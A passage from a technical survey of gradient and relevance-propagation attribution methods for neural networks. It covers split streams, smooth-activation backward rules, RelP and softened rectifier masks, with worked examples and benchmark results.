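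The method can still separate two objects in different parts of an image, because convergence in convolutional layers is mostly local. It is less effective at showing which details of one object matter for which class. Combining LRP-0 in the fully connected layers with an αβ rule in the convolutional layers has a similar limit. On VGG-16, randomizing the weights changed these maps mainly by making some areas stronger and others weaker. On ResNet-50, whose last convolutional layers cover almost the whole image, the combination did not prevent convergence across the image.

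### Separate positive and negative streams

*Hidden Monotonicity* keeps the negative evidence by rewriting the network so that it has no negative weights. It splits every value into a positive and a negative stream whose difference is the original value. Positive weights keep a signal in its stream, and negative weights move it to the other. At a rectifier, the method uses the identity

ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b.

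In the example network at the input (2, 1), h2 becomes the pair (2, 1) and h3 becomes (2, 2). Unit h3 is inactive and its two values cancel, but both streams still contain information about it. The score f = 2 becomes 8 − 6. A signal that crosses two negative weights returns to the stream it started in, so support like that from x2 to f through h2 is kept.

SplitLRP then applies relevance propagation to the two streams. On 566 test images with VGG-16, one version placed its highest score on the object in 87% of cases, against 68% for a standard relevance rule that favours positive weights. But this version did not rank pixels well. Replacing its highest-ranked pixels lowered the class score less than replacing pixels in random order.

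SplitLRP was also insensitive to randomization. With random weights in the last three layers of VGG-16, the rank correlation with the original map was still about 1.00, although the structural similarity fell to between 0.45 and 0.56. *Hidden Monotonicity* attributes the insensitivity to the nonnegative weights in the split network, and the convergence theorem points to the same cause. SplitLRP preserves negative evidence in the forward pass, but its backward pass is again a product of matrices without negative entries.

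Two related methods that use gradients of the split network, SplitGrad and SplitCAM, reacted much more strongly to the random weights. At each layer, they subtract α times the signal that would result from replacing all later weights with their absolute values. This removes part of the large positive signal that different outputs share. With α = 0 they remove nothing, and with α = 0.5 only a multiple of the ordinary gradient remains. On VGG-16, both methods located objects best with α between 0.35 and 0.4, which removes most but not all of the shared signal.

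## Graded masks: smooth activations and softened backward rules

Many current networks, language models above all, use smooth activation functions instead of rectifiers. The two most common are

SiLU(z) = z · σ(z) and GELU(z) = z · Φ(z).

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the sigmoid function, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is smaller than z. Both factors rise gradually from 0 to 1 as z grows, whereas the rectifier's indicator mask jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. A unit with a negative pre-activation still passes a small negative value to the next layer. Active and inactive units are therefore not clearly separated, so a backward rule needs a graded mask, and more than one is available.

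### The derivative and the gate ratio

The derivative and the gate ratio f(z)/z agree for rectifiers but not for SiLU. Its gate ratio is σ(z), while its derivative has a second term:

SiLU′(z) = σ(z) + z · σ(z)(1 − σ(z)).

| z | SiLU(z) | Gate ratio | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.24 | 0.12 | −0.09 |
| −1 | −0.27 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 1.76 | 0.88 | 1.09 |

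SiLU reaches its minimum near z = −1.28 and decreases as z rises toward that point. At z = −2, the gradient therefore flips the sign of the backward signal, while the gate ratio only shrinks it. At z = 2, the gradient amplifies the signal slightly, because raising z also opens the gate further. Both are valid, since the derivative measures the effect of a small change in z and the ratio measures the fraction of z that gets through. GELU behaves similarly, with a ratio of 0.02 and a derivative of −0.09 at z = −2.

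*DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) splits the derivative in this way for every layer of a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. It writes each layer as a linear operator that depends on the input, so the layer's derivative is the operator itself plus a term for how the operator changes with the input. *DAVE* drops the second term because it can amplify tiny fluctuations. For example, the gate 1 + 0.01 · sin(1000z) stays within 1% of 1, but near z = 1 its second term swings between about −10 and 10.

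SiLU is much better behaved, as its second term never exceeds about 0.22 in size, but the differences compound along a path. Along a path through ten units with z = 2, the derivatives multiply the signal by 2.4, while the gate ratios multiply it by 0.28.

### The identity rule and the half rule

Relevance propagation requires conservation, so its identity rule multiplies the signal by the gate ratio f(z)/z instead of the derivative. If the signal G arrives at the activation, the rule passes on G · f(z)/z. Multiplying this by z gives G · f(z), which is the relevance that arrived, so relevance crosses the activation unchanged, as it does at a rectifier. With G = 1, using the derivative would change a relevance of 1.76 at z = 2 to 2.18, and a relevance of −0.24 at z = −2 to +0.18.

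A program implements the rule by computing z · σ(z) as usual but treating σ(z) as a constant in the backward pass.

Replacing the rectifiers in the example network with SiLU shows the effect. At (2, 1), the score becomes f = 2.86 − 0.73 − 0.54 = 1.59. Unit h3 now lowers the score, because its activation is −0.27 and its output weight is 2. The two masks give these results:

| Mask | Signals passed by h1, h2, h3 | Map times input | Sum |
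|---|---|---|---|
| Gate ratio | 0.95, −0.73, 0.54 | (−0.63, 2.22) | 1.59 |
| Derivative | 1.09, −0.93, 0.14 | (0.03, 2.16) | 2.19 |

Only the gate ratio gives contributions that add up to the actual score. With it, x1's contribution to f is negative, while the derivative shows that small changes in x1 have almost no effect. Setting x1 to zero raises the score to 2.46, which is consistent with that negative sign.

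Recent language models often contain a second obstacle to conservation, a gated layer that multiplies two weighted sums g and u to give SiLU(g) · u. If g = 2 and u = 3, the output is 5.28. The identity rule conserves relevance through SiLU, but each factor of the product still receives the full 5.28, for a total of 10.57. The half rule divides the signal to each branch by two, so each gets 2.64.

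The reason is a theorem of Euler's. If multiplying all of a function's inputs by t multiplies its output by tᵏ, then the inputs times their derivatives add up to k times the output. A layer of weighted sums and rectifiers without biases has k = 1, so Gradient×Input conserves the score. A gated layer has k = 2 once its SiLU gate is held constant. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this argument to show that without the half rule, attribution doubles each time a path passes through a gated layer. Ten such layers would multiply it by 1,024.

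Layer normalization has the opposite problem because it divides a layer's values by their standard deviation. Doubling all the values leaves the output unchanged, so k is 0 and, apart from learned offsets, Gradient×Input sums to zero. Relevance propagation therefore treats the divisor as a constant too, which restores k = 1. Most tests of the identity rule also change how normalization is treated, so they don't isolate the effect of either one.

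Both the identity rule and the half rule measure contributions from zero. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead measures them from a reference run that replaces the prompt tokens under study with an end-of-text token. At an activation function, it uses the same slope as DeepLIFT's Rescale rule. At a product, it multiplies the change in each factor by the average of the other factor over the two runs. If the reference values are zero, the slope becomes the gate ratio and the average becomes half the original value, which gives the half rule.

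Zero is a convenient reference value for a hidden unit, but a language model may never produce it. Liang and colleagues compared DeltaTrace with AttnLRP, a relevance method for transformers, on 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks with the language model Qwen3-8B. They masked the tokens each method ranked highest and measured how quickly the probability of the model's response fell. By this measure, DeltaTrace ranked the tokens better on 12 of the tasks. The methods differ in how they treat attention as well as in their references, so the reference may not be the only cause.

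### Comparisons with plain gradients

AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) uses the identity rule at activation functions, splits relevance equally at products and adds special rules for attention. Wróbel and colleagues compared it with Gradient×Input on four vision transformers, measuring, among other things, how often the highest-scoring location fell on the correct object. For the three networks trained with labels, this share was 30–33% with Gradient×Input and 54–58% with AttnLRP. For the network trained without labels, it rose only from 33.3% to 37.5%. The attention rules may account for much of the gain.

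The clearest comparison for language models comes from Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*. They wanted to predict the results of activation patching, an experiment that replaces one internal activation with its value from a different prompt and measures the change in the output. Running this experiment for every component is expensive. A cheaper approximation, attribution patching, multiplies the change in the activation by the gradient:

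(a_patch − a) · G.

RelP keeps this formula but replaces G with the coefficient from relevance propagation. It uses the identity rule, treats the divisor in normalization layers as constant and, in models with gated layers, applies the half rule. It leaves the backward pass through attention unchanged.

The test used 100 pairs of prompts in which two people go somewhere and one gives the other an object. The model has to name the recipient, and the second prompt of each pair swaps the two names. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues then correlated both approximations with the true patching effects in eight models. They did this separately for attention outputs, for the outputs of the fully connected layers (MLPs) and for the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output. Some of the results were:

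| Model and component | Plain gradient | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, MLP outputs | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 Large, MLP outputs | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| GPT-2 Large, residual stream | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Gemma2-2B, MLP outputs | 0.910 | 0.952 |
| Qwen2-7B, MLP outputs | 0.471 | 0.622 |
| Qwen2-7B, residual stream | 0.230 | 0.549 |
| GPT-2 Small, attention outputs | 0.979 | 0.962 |

RelP did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons, with the one exception in the last row of the table. GPT-2 has no gated layers, so the half rule played no part in RelP's large gains on that model. That leaves the identity rule and the normalization rule, which Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not test separately. Nanda, a co-author, had earlier blamed layer normalization for the failures of attribution patching in the residual stream, so the normalization rule may be responsible for much of the improvement.

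Arora and colleagues, who developed the same method independently, applied it in January 2026 to single neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The model had to choose the right verb form after phrases such as "The parents". They kept the neurons with the highest scores and replaced all other neurons' activations with their averages. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb. Integrated gradients needed more neurons and ten backward passes, compared with RelP's one.

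The researchers also used RelP to trace how the model gets from Dallas to Texas to Austin when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Suppressing the neurons that RelP had linked to Texas made the model name the capitals of other states. This is good evidence that RelP can find neurons that affect the answer, but it does not show that a plain gradient would have missed them.

Arora and colleagues compared RelP with plain gradients on a benchmark for finding the attention heads and MLPs behind a behaviour. The score measures how far the selected part of the model departs from the full model's behaviour, so lower is better. Both methods averaged 0.08 over five tasks. RelP was better on a set of difficult science questions (0.15 against 0.18) and worse on an easier set (0.15 against 0.11). RelP's large advantage on GPT-2 did not carry over to this model and these larger components.

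In October 2026, Im, Oldfield and colleagues reported a setting in which RelP did poorly, in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*. They asked two reasoning models whether the writer of an online post was in the wrong, sometimes adding a hint that the user thought so. They then trained a small module to edit the model's activations at each token so that its next-word probabilities changed as if someone had added or removed the hint. They used attribution methods to predict how much each edit mattered, and checked the predictions by removing edits one at a time.

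In the two models, the median rank correlation between prediction and effect was 0.18 and 0.16 for RelP, and 0.58 and 0.68 for integrated gradients. The size of the edit also predicted its effect better than RelP did, with correlations of 0.36 and 0.53. RelP used coefficients from a single point, the unedited model, while integrated gradients averaged over 16 steps from no edits to full edits. RelP's weaker result may therefore be due to using one point rather than to the gate ratio. Im and colleagues did not test a plain gradient, which would have separated the two explanations.

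### Positive-only rules with negative activations

Rectified activations are never negative, so a contribution aᵢwᵢⱼ is positive only if its weight is positive. The positive-only rule therefore gives the same result whether it keeps positive weights or positive contributions. With SiLU or GELU, the two versions differ.

Suppose a unit receives activations of 2 and −0.2 through weights of 1 and −3, so the contributions are 2 and 0.6. The version that keeps positive contributions gives the second input 23% of the relevance, while the version that keeps positive weights gives it none. If the second weight is 5 instead, the contributions are 2 and −1. Both weights are now positive, so the version that keeps positive weights divides both contributions by their sum, 1, and gives the inputs 200% and −100% of the relevance. A map meant to contain only positive scores can therefore contain negative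 ones.

Chefer and colleagues (2020) encountered this problem when they adapted relevance propagation to transformers with GELU. Their rule sums only the non-negative contributions, where a contribution is an activation times its weight. Each contribution's share of the total then lies between 0 and 1, so the shares cannot cancel.

Their rule leaves another problem unsolved, which arises in units with negative pre-activations. Suppose a SiLU unit has contributions of 1 and −3, so its activation is SiLU(−2) = −0.24, and its weight to the output is −1. The unit adds 0.24 to the output because of the contribution of −3, but the positive-only rule gives all the credit to the contribution of 1, which on its own would have lowered the output by 0.73. A rectifier would have output zero here, leaving no relevance to divide. If a smooth unit has no positive contributions, its relevance disappears,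 as happened to nearly half the score in ConvNeXt.

Wróbel and colleagues also tested Chefer's method. For the standard vision transformer, its highest score fell on the correct object in 55.0% of cases, compared with 32.7% for Gradient×Input. Chefer's method also weights attention maps by their gradients, so this result provides little evidence about the treatment of negative activations.

### Softening the mask of a rectifier

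A graded mask can also replace the indicator mask in a network that does use rectifiers. This makes it possible to test the hard mask directly. Satkiewicz and colleagues, in work from 2025 that they revised in 2026, leave the forward pass alone and change the backward rule at a rectifier to

R · Φ(z/τ).

The temperature τ controls how gradually the mask opens. At the default τ = 0.6, a unit passes half of its signal at z = 0, 84% at z = 0.6 and 16% at z = −0.6. At τ = 1, the mask equals GELU's gate ratio. The backward pass therefore treats the units as GELU-like units under the identity rule, while the original rectifiers still produce the predictions. Mehrpanah and colleagues had also replaced sharp bends with smooth ones, but they trained a new network for each version.

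The rule softens max-pooling in a similar way. Instead of sending the whole signal to the largest value in a neighbourhood, it gives position i the share

exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ),

with τ = 0.3. In a neighbourhood with the values 0.2, 0.9, 0 and 0.4, the largest value gets 75% of the signal and the others get 7%, 4% and 14%.

#### The averaging argument

Satkiewicz and colleagues motivate the normal distribution function by considering inputs close to the given one. If a unit's pre-activation over these inputs is normally distributed with mean z and standard deviation τ, it is positive with probability Φ(z/τ). The softened mask is therefore the average of the hard mask over those inputs.

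In the example network, the softened rule gives f the map (−0.05, 2.05) at (2, 1), close to the correct (0, 2). The error arises because h3 is inactive but still passes 5% of its signal. At the kink (1, 1), the map is (−0.5, 2.5), the same as the SmoothGrad average. Between (1.01, 1) and (0.99, 1), the map's entries change by a total of about 0.03, while the gradient's change by 2.

The argument is weaker in a deep network, where the gradient multiplies the masks along each path. The average of that product equals the product of the averages only if the masks switch independently. If two units on a path are each active half the time and always switch together, the true average is 1/2, but the softened rule gives 1/4. Satkiewicz and colleagues accept that independence is less plausible with attention and layer normalization, and they leave already smooth gates unchanged.

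#### Design and results

The experiment used 1,000 ImageNet validation images and three trained networks: ResNet50, a version of VG​G with 11 layers, and PVT, a vision transformer. Satkiewicz and colleagues replaced the gradient with their rule in four procedures: the plain gradient map, SmoothGrad, FusionGrad (which adds noise to the weights as well as the input) and gradient ascent, which changes the image step by step to raise a class score. They compared each pair on five measures:

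- Infidelity is the average squared error when one uses the map to predict how the score changes after replacing patches of the image with random values.
- Maximum sensitivity is the largest relative change in the map under slight noise in the input.
- Focus is the share of the map that falls on images of the target class in a mosaic of several images.
- Faithfulness correlation compares the total score of masked patches with the resulting drop in the class score.
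- Monotonicity correlation compares the scores of groups of pixels with how strongly random changes to those pixels affect the class score.

For the plain gradient and its softened version, the averages were:

| Measure | Better if | ResNet50, gradient | ResNet50, softened | VGG, gradient | VGG, softened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | lower | 83.3 | 6.0 | 100.1 | 16.3 |
| Maximum sensitivity | lower | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.21 |
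| Focus | higher | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Faithfulness correlation | higher | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Monotonicity correlation | higher | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.38 |

Across all four procedures, the softened rule was better in 33 of the 40 comparisons on the two convolutional networks, worse in 3 and inconclusive in 4. All three losses were on the correlation measures, in procedures that already averaged over noise. For example, SmoothGrad's monotonicity correlation on VGG fell from 0.39 to 0.31. If averaging over noise has already smoothed out the kinks, softening the masks may have little left to improve on these measures.

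Satkiewicz and colleagues kept PVT's original GELU gates, so the PVT experiment does not test softening. It compares the gate ratio with the derivative, together with changes to attention and layer normalization. The new rule was better in 13 of 20 comparisons and worse in 4. For the plain gradient, infidelity fell from 8.9 to 6.3 and focus rose from 0.56 to 0.62, but maximum sensitivity worsened slightly, from 1.03 to 1.07.

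#### Rectifiers or pooling

Further runs on ResNet50 help separate the effect of softening the rectifiers from that of softening the pooling. With a pooling temperature of 0.01, almost the whole signal goes to the maximum, as in an ordinary backward pass. Softening the rectifiers at this temperature still lowered infidelity from 83.3 to 5.8 and raised focus from 0.63 to 0.71. Maximum sensitivity fell to 0.33, and softening the pooling as well lowered it to 0.12. In VGG, which has more pooling layers, softened pooling also made the maps more stable, but it raised infidelity from 9.1 to 16.3.

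The hard mask at the rectifier therefore causes much of the gradient's poor performance on these measures. This result is easier to interpret than the 2015 comparison because the softened rule keeps both positive and negative signals and does not multiply the map by the input. A saliency method can become much more stable and predict large changes better without discarding negative evidence. These measures do not test whether hard masks also confine a map to small parts of an object, since focus measures whether the map falls on the right image, not how much of the object it covers.

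The averaging argument explains only part of the improvement. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy inputs directly, yet its infidelity on ResNet50 was 66.9. Input noise may shift pre-activations by different amounts in different layers, while the softened rule assumes the same spread in every layer. The softened rule is also faster, taking 0.1 seconds for ten images, compared with 2.6 seconds for SmoothGrad.

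#### What the measures reward

Some of these measures favour smooth maps by design. A map that never changes has a maximum sensitivity of zero, so deconvolution in a network without pooling would get a perfect score. Infidelity replaces whole patches, which can push many units across their kinks, so an average over nearby gradients should predict the resulting change in output better than the exact gradient at one point.

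Another measure, Random Logit, tests class sensitivity by correlating the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen one. A value near zero is best. On ResNet50, the average rose from 0.032 to 0.062 with the softened rule. Positive and negative correlations cancel in this average, so it can be this small even when the two maps are strongly related in every image.

The spread of the correlations is more informative. Their standard deviation rose from 0.23 to 0.42, so the typical correlation between the maps for two classes nearly doubled in size. It also grew with the temperature of the rectifier mask:

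| Rectifier mask | Standard deviation of the correlation |
|---|---|
| Hard mask and hard pooling | 0.23 |
| τ = 0.3 | 0.26 |
| τ = 0.4 | 0.32 |
| τ = 0.5 | 0.39 |
| τ = 0.6 | 0.42 |
| τ = 1 | 0.45 |

On VGG, the increase was smaller, from 0.29 to 0.33. A very high temperature would turn every mask into 1/2, so the map of a network without pooling would be the same for every image, as with deconvolution. On ResNet50, the faithfulness correlation had already fallen from 0.39 to 0.33 at τ = 1, although maximum sensitivity improved a little further.

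The softened signal still retains information about the class. When Satkiewicz and colleagues used it for ten steps of ascent towards the class "ostrich", necks, eyes and beaks appeared in photographs that contained no ostriches. The same procedure with ordinary gradients mostly produced noise. They suggest that the maps for different classes resemble each other partly because the classes share visual features, but did not test this.
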